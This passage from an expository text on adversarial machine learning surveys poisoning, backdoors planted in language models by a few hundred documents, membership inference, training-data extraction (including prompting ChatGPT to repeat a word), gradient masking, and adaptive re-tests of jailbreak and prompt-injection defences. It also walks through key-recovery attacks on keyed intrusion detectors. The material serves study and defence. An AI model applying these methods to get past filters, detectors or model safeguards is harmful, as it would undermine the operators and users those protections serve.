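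Unlike changing a key, retraining helps the attacker here. Instead of poisoning heavily for one week, he can add a little chaff in the first week and slightly more each week after. Each new detector learns from traffic that the previous one accepted, so it tolerates somewhat more chaff. In multi-week simulations, this method reached evasion rates as high as the one-week attack's with far less chaff. The simulated traffic followed the same pattern every week because the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently, even without an attacker.

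The same researchers made the detector harder to poison by replacing its measure of variation. Standard PCA uses the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Their version uses the median distance from the median, which hardly moves unless a large share of the values change. They also tested it against the globally informed attacker, whose poisoning distorted it much less than it distorted standard PCA. An operator who uses this version doesn't have to assume that the attacker's knowledge of the traffic is limited.

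### When the size of the training set does not matter

A poisoner who wants to change the weight of a common word, such as "prize" in the four-word filter, needs to know roughly how large the data set is. An operator could hope that a very large data set would be safe if its size were secret.

This hope fails if the attacker chooses something that the clean data do not contain. Suppose he wants SpamBayes to react to a nonsense word, "florbex", that no genuine e-mail has ever used. After n attack e-mails, N_S(w) = n and N_H(w) = 0, so P(w) = 1. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word's score is

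f(w) = (0.5 + n) / (1 + n),

which does not depend on the amount of other mail. Nine attack e-mails raise the score to 0.95 whether the operator has ten thousand messages or ten million.

A small number of planted documents can also poison a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to a task.

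The word-score formula explains why this might happen but does not prove that language models work the same way. The experiments also tested a simple backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) in models much smaller than the largest commercial ones. It is less clear how many more documents an attacker needs as the training set grows if he wants to change a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, where clean data would counteract his documents. For backdoors, at least, he may not need to know how much training data there is.

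### Inferring properties of the data

If an operator releases a classifier but keeps its training data private, the classifier's parameters may still reveal something about the data. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, described an attack now known as property inference. It aims to learn a general fact about the training set, such as whether most of the speakers in it were women, without recovering any single record. They were concerned with commercial secrets. If two speech recognisers use the same well-known algorithm, the better one probably owes its advantage to its data, and a competitor would like to know what the data contain.

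The attacker must have the whole classifier and know its algorithm. He then proceeds as follows:

1. He picks a property, for example "all the speakers had Indian accents".
2. He collects many training sets of his own, about half with the property and half without.
3. He trains a classifier on each set and records its parameters.
4. He trains a further classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell from the parameters whether a training set had the property.
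5. He applies the meta-classifier to the parameters of the target.

Ateniese and colleagues tried this on a speech recogniser, using 11,137 recordings from a public collection. The recogniser stores the averages and variances of a set of sound measurements for each phoneme, or basic speech sound. The meta-classifier correctly identified the training speakers' accent from these numbers for 91% of 1,016 phoneme models, even though accent was never one of the recogniser's features. The rate rose to about 97% when the researchers kept only the five phonemes that differed most between accents.

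A second experiment tested whether a classifier of internet traffic had been trained on visits to Google. The meta-classifier was right about 96% of the time. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because it counts individual data points stored inside 70 classifiers, and points from one classifier could have been used both to train and to test the meta-classifier. In both experiments, the property was also either entirely present in a training set or entirely absent from it. It would presumably be harder to distinguish a training set with 40% Indian speakers from one with 50%.

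A spammer might learn through property inference that a filter was trained mainly on mail from business users. He could then collect similar mail to improve his substitute model, or write his advertisements in a style that was rare in the training data.

### Testing whether a record was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record tries to find out whether the classifier was trained on it. The answer could harm the person the record describes. For example, if a hospital trained a classifier only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

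The simplest test relies on the fact that classifiers tend to do better on examples they were trained on. The attacker submits the record x and computes the loss against its correct label, which is small when the classifier is confident and right. If the loss is below a threshold, he guesses that x was in the training set. But some records are easy for any classifier, and this test would wrongly flag them.

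A better test compares the classifier with others. The attacker trains many classifiers of his own, some with x in their training data and some without, and records how confident each one is about x. He then calculates

Λ = p(c | x was in the training set) / p(c | x was not in the training set),

where c is the target's confidence, and guesses "in" if Λ is large. Suppose confidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds, averages 6 with x and 4 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target's confidence is 5.5, a normal distribution gives Λ = e ≈ 2.7, so the observation is 2.7 times as likely if x was in the training set.

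*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), which introduced a test of this form, also changed how researchers report success. Earlier work often gave average accuracy, but an attack that is right 60% of the time may be slightly better than chance for everyone or highly accurate for a few people. The paper recommends fixing a very low rate of false accusations and counting how many members the attack identifies at that rate. For a classifier of small photographs, the test found about 8% of members while wrongly accusing only 0.1% of non-members. An attacker could therefore be fairly sure about some members, although most were safe.

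Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. These models train on enormous amounts of text, much of it used only about once, and texts outside the training set often overlap with texts inside it. The paper also found that some apparent successes came from comparing older training texts with newer outside texts, so the attacks may have detected date instead of membership. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) used a more compute-intensive method, which involves training comparison models. Its attacks did better than guessing, but in practical settings they scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

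Membership inference gives a spammer little help in evading a filter, because he rarely cares whether one specific e-mail was in the training set. In the four-word filter, removing one spam message that contains "prize" lowers that word's weight from 3 to about 2.98. A message with so little effect on the filter is hard to detect, and knowing it was in the training set would not change what the spammer should write.

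### Extracting training examples

Some models contain training examples that anyone with the parameters can read. A support vector machine with a curved boundary usually stores the examples closest to that boundary, because it compares every new input with them. Distributing such a classifier therefore reveals part of its training set.

Neural networks can memorise training examples, even though they do not store them explicitly. These examples are easiest to extract from language models, because they produce text. The attacker generates many passages and looks for ones to which the model assigns a surprisingly high probability, given how varied the text is. For example, if the model assigns a high probability to a list of random-looking digits, the list probably came from the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) used this approach on GPT-2, an early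 model from OpenAI, and found that 604 of 1,800 candidate passages were memorised. Some contained people's contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200 by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly, which eventually made it produce other text.

These numbers don't convert easily into a rate. A third of the best candidates were real, but they were a tiny share of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, and passages that occur many times in the data are much more likely to come out. The results also don't carry over directly to a spam filter, which returns only a label or a score. Its operator has more reason to worry about someone copying the training file than about someone extracting text through the filter.

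### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a training procedure can reveal about any one record. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be two data sets that differ in at most one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result t,

Pr[M(D₁) = t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) = t].

If ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so someone who sees the trained classifier can learn little about whether a given record was in the data. This holds even if he knows every other record and the procedure, so the guarantee satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the random numbers that the procedure used must stay secret.

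The definition directly limits membership inference. Add up the inequality over all the results that would lead the attacker to say "in", and it follows that

rate of members identified ≤ e^ε × rate of non-members wrongly accused.

With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can identify at most about 0.27% of members, compared with the 8% in the photograph experiment. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and the limit rises to nearly 15%.

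An operator could make the four-word filter differentially private by adding noise to its word counts. Suppose he has 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate e-mails, and doesn't mind revealing those two totals. "Prize" appears in 4,000 of the spam e-mails and 500 of the legitimate ones. One e-mail can change at most four counts, each by one, so he can achieve ε = 1 by adding to every count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 4. The typical error is about 6. If the noise turns 4,000 into 3,994 and 500 into 506, the weight of "prize" becomes log₂(3,994/506), or about 2.98, instead of 3.

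Differential privacy hides the influence of any single record, but not the patterns shared by many records, which a useful classifier relies on. If a spam filter is trained this way, nobody can tell whether a particular person's e-mail was in the data, but everyone with access to the filter can still see that "prize" counts heavily against a message. A spammer only needs to know how the filter treats such words, and noise large enough to hide this would also stop the filter from using them.

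Ateniese and colleagues made the same point about property inference. They trained a traffic classifier on 70 data sets, with and without differential privacy, and plotted the centres of the groups it found. In both versions, the plots looked clearly different depending on whether the data included visits to Google. They did not report a success rate for this test, but the definition of differential privacy would lead one to expect the result, since whether the data contains Google traffic does not depend on any one record.

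The definition also limits poisoning, but only by attackers who control very few records. If an attacker adds k records, the probability of any given result can change by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one planted e-mail can change it by at most about 11%, but the limit for a hundred is a factor of more than 22,000.

### When secret data does hinder an attacker

Keeping the training data secret helps most when the data are unlike anything an outsider could collect. A filter trained on the mail of one engineering firm may treat "gasket" as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. A spammer who trains a substitute on general mail won't discover this and will have to use weaker words such as "meeting". He could guess it from the firm's website, but doing that for thousands of firms takes time. Someone who wants to defraud this particular firm would probably make the effort.

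Secrecy also makes some poisoning attacks less efficient or more conspicuous. The dictionary attacker had to send several times the organisation's volume of text because he didn't know its vocabulary, and the network attacker who saw only one link got floods through 10 percentage points less often than the one who saw every link. The attacker who saw one link could have made up the difference by adding more chaff, but at a greater risk of detection. An operator benefits from this only if he monitors what goes into the training set.

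The training data still make a poor key. If someone steals the 200 e-mails, the operator can collect 200 more and retrain the filter, but the stolen ones will still be a good guide to it, just as an old substitute model would be. Collecting new e-mails also doesn't restore the privacy of the people who wrote the stolen ones.

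## Defences that only hide a classifier's weaknesses

A designer can also hide a classifier's weaknesses without keeping any part of it secret. Many attacks follow the gradient, so a classifier with a useless gradient looks strong in tests even if anyone can read its code and parameters. The inputs that fool it still exist, and an attacker can find them in other ways. Researchers repeatedly mistook this effect for robustness, so they began to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to their own tests.

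### How rounding flattens a gradient

The gradient, which tells an attacker which small change moves the score most, is simply the slope of the score when there is only one feature. Suppose a spam filter measures x, the percentage of letters in a message that are capitals, and computes

s(x) = x − 4.5.

The filter sends a message to junk if its score, s, is greater than zero. The score always rises by 1 for each percentage point of capitals, x, so a spammer whose advertisement has 4.8% capitals can tell that using fewer will lower the score. At 4.4% he gets through. The operator might then round x to the nearest whole number before computing the score.

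| Capitals | Score without rounding | Slope | Score with rounding | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.3 (junk) | 1 | 0.5 (junk) | 0 |
| 4.6% | 0.1 (junk) | 1 | 0.5 (junk) | 0 |
| 4.4% | −0.1 (inbox) | 1 | −0.5 (inbox) | 0 |

The rounded score has zero slope except where it jumps, so a program that follows the slope never leaves its starting point. But the boundary is still at 4.5%, so the advertisement with 4.4% capitals still reaches the inbox.

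This is gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the misclassified inputs in place. A spammer who knows about the rounding can ignore it when he works out the slope and include it again when he checks the verdict. One who doesn't know can try a few values of x, or follow the slope of a substitute filter that doesn't round. This is easy with one feature, but an image has thousands, so a masked gradient can defeat an attack program that hasn't been adapted to the defence. A tester who runs only that program will conclude that the classifier is robust.

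Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier trained on inputs from one weak attack may learn a distorted gradient that defeats that attack, while its decision boundary barely moves. Papernot treats masking as a form of closed design, which makes attacks harder but doesn't stop an attacker who adapts.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against a white-box attacker, and none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, using attacks adapted to each one.

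Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could typically change each pixel's brightness by up to about 3% of the full range, which people barely notice. Four of the seven masking defences, tested on their own, had 0% accuracy on the altered images. Two others had 5% and 9%, and the partially defeated one had 55%. The data sets and limits varied, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training on altered images, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy. The researchers could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

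One of the defeated defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembles the rounding example. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for the encoding alone and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding gave more than 30% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool. The designers had trained the classifier against an attack that the encoding already weakened, so the classifier never learned to resist a stronger one.

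Their own results contained a clue. Images prepared on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Extra knowledge can't make the best attack weaker, so the white-box attack must have been a poor one. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- Random search finds misclassified inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
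- The attack does no better when the tester allows larger changes.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes, although the attacker could then replace the whole image.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into rules for testing. They cite Kerckhoffs and tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They consider it unreasonable to expect the defence algorithm to stay secret, even when a test gives the attacker only black-box access to the model.

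A test must therefore include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against earlier defences. According to the guidelines, nothing justifies studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker, and they later regretted not making that purpose clear.

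The rules allow a defender to keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by queries. A classifier's parameters meet neither condition.

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to say what the attacker wants, knows and can change, to report accuracy on unaltered inputs, and to try attacks that don't use gradients. They ask researchers to publish their code and trained models as well. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the nine defences as testing them. The case for publishing is the one Saltzer and Schroeder made for open design, that outsiders can review a mechanism only if they can see it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could still pass their entire checklist.

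### Re-tests since 2020

In 2017, almost no published defence had been tested by its own designers against an adaptive attack. By 2018, a third had, and by 2020 nearly all had. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline classifier.

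The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defence, and all who replied accepted the results. The re-test shows that the original tests gave no good reason to believe in the ideas behind the defences, though, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not prove those ideas worthless.

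One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masked the gradient on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to an image cause abrupt changes in the score. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists one such network with 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but only 7.4% in a test that restarted one of the four attacks 30 times. It also cites a result of 0.16% for another such network under an attack adapted to the defence. AutoAttack's creators applied it to more than 50 defended models and found that the original papers had often overstated accuracy by more than ten percentage points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). But a fixed set of attacks can fail against a new defence just as a single attack can, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing.

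The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which users coax a model into harmful answers, and prompt injections, in which outsiders hide instructions in text that the model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of those papers had relied on fixed lists of old attack texts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes another re-test from 2025, in which attacks defeated all eight prompt injection defences, succeeding more than 50% of the time.

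A defence can fail in this way even if its designers hide nothing. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a detector for language models that look up documents. The detector's rules and thresholds are public, and an attacker who has read the specification can get past it, so it is useful only against people who haven't.

Even careful adaptive tests can miss weaknesses in a defence. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies defences against model inversion, which reconstructs typical training examples from a trained model. The designers of one defence had tried several variations of the attack and found no serious leak. The attack revealed more about the training data when it combined two changes that they had not tried together.

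These failures are not a random sample, because researchers who want to break defences may choose ones that look breakable. The 2018 study is less prone to this bias because it took one conference and covered every defence there that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. By 2025, later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025).

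### Whether full-knowledge tests are too harsh

A real spammer can't read a mail provider's parameters, so it seems unreasonable to reject a defence that would stop him because it fails against someone who can read them. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) calls attackers with limited knowledge the realistic case. It presents a malware detector that rounds its inputs. One black-box attack on the detector succeeded only 24.3% of the time and needed 2,847 queries on average.

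The objection doesn't apply to the re-tests of 2018 and 2020, which checked each defence against its designers' own claim of white-box robustness. Designers can make a weaker claim. Under the 2019 guidelines, a spam detector whose attacker has no direct access to the model needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. In the spam detector's test, the simulated attacker may not know the model's parameters but still knows that the detector rounds its inputs.

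Gradient masking also protects poorly against realistic attackers. It mainly hinders attackers who compute gradients on the classifier itself, which requires its parameters. A spammer without the parameters would use a substitute model, whose gradients are not masked. Thermometer encoding, for example, did worse against adversarial images prepared on another model than against its designers' white-box attack.

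The objection is stronger when it concerns the effort an attack takes. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a classifier more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly discount any defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors. They are right if the question is whether a successful attack exists. But an operator may also care how many spammers will bother to attack, so a tenfold increase in the effort required is still useful to him.

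He should then claim a delay, not robustness, and measure it against the best attack he can devise. One existing attack needs 2,847 queries, but an attack designed for that detector might need far fewer. Designing one may also become easier. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents 51 implementations of published defences to break, and the best agent succeeded on 21%. That was in March 2025, so current agents can probably break more.

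### Adversarial training

Adversarial training moves the boundary instead of hiding it. For each training example, the designer searches for the permitted change that most increases the loss, then trains the classifier to give the altered example its correct label. Formally, he chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where x is an example, y its correct label and ℓ the loss. In practice, he can only approximate the maximum, by running a gradient attack at every training step.

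Suppose the operator of the capitals filter assumes that spammers can reduce x by 0.5. A spammer could then cut the advertisement from 4.8% capitals to 4.3%, so training on the altered version lowers the threshold to, say, 4.2%. Knowing the new threshold doesn't help the spammer, because he can't get below 4.3%. But a legitimate message with 4.4% capitals, which used to reach the inbox, now goes to junk.

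The method has held up well under public attack. The version that kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 re-test came from Mądry and colleagues, and RobustBench lists their model at 44.04% under stronger attacks. Later models are much better. The leaders on the same photographs, as of April 2026, compare with an undefended network as follows:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
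|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry seems to give up only about one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, but its designers trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues that such comparisons hide much of the lost accuracy. The best undefended classifier of these photographs reaches 99.5%, nearly six points more than the top entry. For the 90 adversarially trained models that Bunzel could compare with an undefended model of the same design, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points, depending on the task. On a harder collection with 100 classes, the RobustBench leader classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

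These classifiers resist the type of change their designers trained them on, and possibly no other. A limit on changes to pixel brightness is easy to state, but a person posting hate speech can swap letters, replace words or rewrite the sentence. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, note that existing methods usually defend against only one of these, so a detector might be 90% accurate against some attacks and 10% against others. These accuracy scores are only upper bounds, since a better attack may exist.

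### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the classifier's answer, so no better attack within those limits can succeed. The four-word spam filter has weights of 3, 2, −1 and −3, so changing one word can lower a message's score by at most 3. The free-prize advertisement scores 5 and would still score at least 2 after any single change. Even if the operator publishes the weights and this proof, a spammer limited to one change can't get the message through. Two changes can lower the score by more than 5, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

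For large neural networks, an exact calculation is usually too slow. Randomised smoothing avoids it by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking a vote among the network's answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies vote for the winning class, the answer can't change while the input moves less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in straight-line distance, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. A small colour photograph has 3,072 brightness values, so an attacker could change all of them by about 1% of the full range without affecting the vote. The proof holds even if he knows the network and how the operator generates the noise.

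*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that smoothing needs a lot of computation and that the distances it certifies are typically smaller than changes people can't see. The RobustBench table includes one certified model, from 2020, which classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy under attack is proven to be at least 32.24%, and the strongest attack on record reduces it to 32.64%. No future attack can therefore lower its score on these test images by more than another 0.4 points, whereas nobody can say how far the leading model's 73.71% might fall.

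A certificate also covers only the input that the operator checked and the changes he chose to allow. It shows that the answer would stay the same under those changes, even if that answer is wrong. The spam filter's proof is correct for one changed word, but it doesn't cover a spammer who changes two.

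## Adding a secret key or randomness to a classifier

No part of an ordinary classifier makes a good key, but a designer can add one. Since 2006, several groups have published the design of a classifier and kept secret only a random key that changes how it processes its inputs. The key is useful if there are too many possible keys to try, different keys lead to substantially different decisions, and the classifier's answers don't reveal the key. The operator must also be able to change it easily and without losing much accuracy.

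### Anagram's secret mask

Anagram, an intrusion detector from 2006, learns what traffic to a server normally contains by storing every n-gram (a run of n consecutive bytes) in its training traffic. A new packet's score is the fraction of its n-grams that Anagram has never seen. An unseen n-gram counts five times if it also occurs in known attacks.

An attacker can lower the score by padding the attack with normal text. If 40 of a packet's 100 n-grams are new, it scores 0.4, and adding 300 normal n-grams lowers this to 0.1. Anagram counters this with randomised testing. A secret mask divides the packet into stretches of at least ten bytes and assigns each stretch to one of two or more parts. Anagram joins the stretches in each part, scores the parts separately and gives the packet the highest score. If the mask happens to put all 40 new n-grams in a part with only 60 normal ones, the packet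 scores 0.4 again. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't tell where to put the normal text.

The number of possible masks is modest. A 100-byte mask with two parts allows about 4.5 million arrangements, fewer than there are five-letter strings. Longer masks and masks with more parts allow many more, but Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, showed that an attacker can find the mask without trying the possibilities one by one. He needs to know only whether each packet sets off an alarm:

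1. He takes a packet that Anagram accepts and replaces the first ten bytes with a byte that hardly ever occurs in normal traffic. If Anagram raises an alarm, he restores the bytes one at a time until the alarm stops. One more odd byte in the same part would now set it off again.
2. He puts a single odd byte at each position in turn. An alarm means that the position belongs to the same part as the start of the packet. The borders of that part lie where the answer changes.
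3. He starts again from the first position that he hasn't yet assigned to a part.

The method can miss a border next to an n-gram that was already new, so Pastrana Portillo repeats it with several packets and takes a vote. With 40 packets, he recovered every two-part mask he tried without error. For seven-part masks, the average error was 7% with 40 packets and 68% with ten.

He gives the average number of queries as 100 to 6,000. The lower figure looks too small, because moving one byte through 128 positions in each of 40 packets takes 5,120 queries for a single part, and the scale on his plot of the results runs to 400,000. Computing time averaged at most about two minutes.

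A sender doesn't normally learn whether an intrusion detector raised an alarm, so the attacker needs another way to find out. Pastrana Portillo suggests the information could come from a consultant with sole access to the detector during an audit, an accomplice inside the organisation, or a measurable difference in response times. He doesn't claim that the attack is practical against a working installation.

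Randomised testing also raises the scores of harmless packets, because Anagram creates n-grams that never occurred in the training traffic when it joins stretches that were not adjacent. The operator has to raise the alarm threshold to compensate, which helps the attacker. An attacker who knows the mask can then place his malicious bytes at the borders, where the mask cuts them up. Pastrana Portillo tried this with a short script that opens a pop-up window in a victim's browser.

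| Version of the attack | Score without a mask | Score with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Padded with normal text | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Arranged around the mask's borders | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Without a mask, the detector flagged the padded version. With a mask, its threshold was 0.55, so it missed the version arranged around the borders. By these figures, it would also have missed the padded version, at 0.53, even though the attacker hadn't used the mask to write it. In this example, the key weakened the detector even against someone who didn't have it. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014), which presents the same attack, calls this form of randomisation a "double-edged sword".

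An attacker only needs to know the mask approximately. If he misplaces a border by a few bytes, he still knows which stretches Anagram will score together. The 4.5 million masks therefore include large groups that are interchangeable to him.

### Delimiters as a key

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) set out to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to intrusion detection. They compared the field to an arms race in which attackers study each new method and find a way around it. They hoped that a key would end the race, as it had in cryptography. Their detector splits web traffic into words at certain characters, called delimiters, and stores every word from normal traffic. It scores each new packet by the percentage of its words that are not among those stored.

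While looking for the best delimiters, Mrdovic and Perunicic noticed that almost any set worked. With ordinary punctuation as delimiters, "GET /news/index.html" contains the words "GET", "news", "index" and "html". If the delimiters are the letters "e" and "n" instead, it contains "GET /", "ws/i", "d" and "x.html". These look like nonsense to a person, but they recur in normal traffic as reliably as the ordinary words do, so a detector can learn them. Mrdovic and Perunicic therefore proposed using a random set of delimiters as the key.

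An attack on the Apache web server illustrates the benefit of keeping the delimiters secret. The attack packet has six stretches whose content doesn't matter, with room for up to 88 characters in total. An attacker who knows the delimiters can lower the packet's score by filling these stretches with words from the site's normal traffic. If he doesn't know them, he can't tell what the detector will count as a word.

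They tested their detector on a week of traffic to their department's web servers and on 15 attacks made with a standard hacking tool.

| Delimiters | Words learned | Highest score of a normal packet | Lowest score of an attack packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen for web traffic | 33,000 | 64 | 55 |
| 20 chosen at random | 42,000 | 47 | 55 |
| 15 chosen at random | 50,000 | 51 | 56 |

The random keys did not reduce accuracy in this test and even separated normal packets from attacks slightly better. They are also fairly easy to change, since the detector only has to relearn its words from about 96 hours of clean traffic. Mrdovic and Perunicic drew their delimiters from 119 character codes, which gives about 2.5 × 10²² possible sets of 20. A computer that tried a billion sets a second would need nearly 800,000 years to try them all. But the 15 attacks came from a tool that used no information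 about the detector, so the test measured only how well the detector works with a key, not how well it keeps the key secret.

### How queries reveal the key of KIDS

In 2010, Mrdovic and Drazenovic presented a keyed detector of this type called KIDS, in which both the learned model and the score depend on the key. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015), Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues found that an attacker can recover the key from feedback on a small number of queries.

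The simpler 2008 scoring rule is enough to show the weakness. Suppose the attacker has copied a short, ordinary request that the detector splits into four known words. To find out whether a semicolon is a delimiter, he adds a semicolon and a nonsense word to the end.

- If the semicolon is a delimiter, the detector finds five words, of which only the nonsense word is new. The score is 1/5, or 20%.
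- If it isn't, the nonsense word runs together with the last word of the request. The detector finds four words, one of them new, and the score is 1/4, or 25%.

The attacker can answer the question with one query, then repeat the test for every other character. If he sees the scores, he can find the whole key with 119 queries, plus a few more if his nonsense word contains a delimiter.

If he sees only whether the detector raises an alarm, he needs a request that scores near the threshold. If the alarm goes off for any score above 20%, the request with four words works, because 25% sets it off and 20% doesn't. A request with three words would score 25% or 33%, and both would set off the alarm. One with five words would score 17% or 20%, and neither would. He doesn't know how many words the detector finds in a request, so he may have to try several. Testing ten requests with every character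 would take 1,190 queries.

The attacker needs so few queries because he can test each part of the key separately. A combination lock has the same fault if each wheel clicks at the right number. A lock with six wheels has a million combinations, but a burglar who hears the clicks needs at most 60 attempts. A good cipher gives a codebreaker no such feedback, because a key with one wrong bit produces a result as meaningless as a key with every bit wrong.

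A designer can't easily remove this fault from a detector. Two delimiter sets that differ in one character split most traffic into the same words, so they must give similar scores for both to recognise normal traffic. An operator could change the key often, but the detector would have to relearn the normal words each time. An attacker who can still see the detector's answers would need only about a hundred more queries to find the new key.

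### When many keys give one boundary

A key can also be useless before anyone submits a query. Suppose the operator of the four-word spam filter secretly changes the order in which the filter reads its words, from "prize", "free", "invoice", "meeting" to "invoice", "prize", "meeting", "free", and then trains it on the reordered data. The weights come out as −1, 3, −3 and 2, which are the old weights in the new order, so the filter gives every message the same score as before. All 4! = 24 possible keys produce the same decision boundary.

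The same thing happens with images if the classifier treats every pixel alike. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which the operator can shuffle in 784! ways, a number with more than 1,900 digits. But a classifier that adds up weighted pixels will learn the same weights in a different order, so an attacker can ignore the shuffle and train an ordinary substitute on unshuffled images. The key makes a difference only if the learning algorithm depends on the order of the pixels. Convolutional networks do, because they detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but shuffling also makes those patterns harder to learn.

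Classifiers with different keys can have different decision boundaries and still share a weakness. Suppose a spam filter scores 1,000 words, each as either +1 (spam) or −1 (harmless). The operator tosses a coin for each word to decide whether the filter will use it, and the results are the secret key. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, far more than a modern cipher has, and two random keys disagree on about half the words. A spammer's advertisement contains 20 spam words, and he adds 40 harmless ones. On average, the filter uses half of each, which gives a score of 10 − 20 = −10. The message goes to junk only if its score is above zero, which happens for about 0.3% of keys, so the spammer gets past the other 99.7% without knowing the key.

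The share of keys that the attacker's best input can defeat is a more useful measure of a classifier's security than the number of keys. A tester can estimate this share by training classifiers with many random keys, preparing an attack on some of them and trying the attack on the rest.

### Secret transformations of images

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied Kerckhoffs's principle to image classification. They put a secret block into the classifier and assumed that the attacker knows everything else, including the architecture and the training and test data, and can see the classifier's output for any image he submits. They reported that the defence worked well against the best-known attacks of the time, but did not consider an attacker who has the key.

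It is legitimate to test a keyed defence without considering an attacker who knows the key, but relying on well-known attacks is a weakness. An adaptive attacker would know that the classifier contains a secret block and would choose an attack that doesn't require knowing the block's contents.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, divided each photograph into small blocks and shuffled the values in every block into the same secret order, both when training the classifier and when using it. A colour block of 4×4 pixels has 48 brightness values, which can be arranged in 48! (about 10⁶¹) orders. The shuffle moves values only within a block, so the picture keeps its broad layout and a convolutional network can still learn from it.

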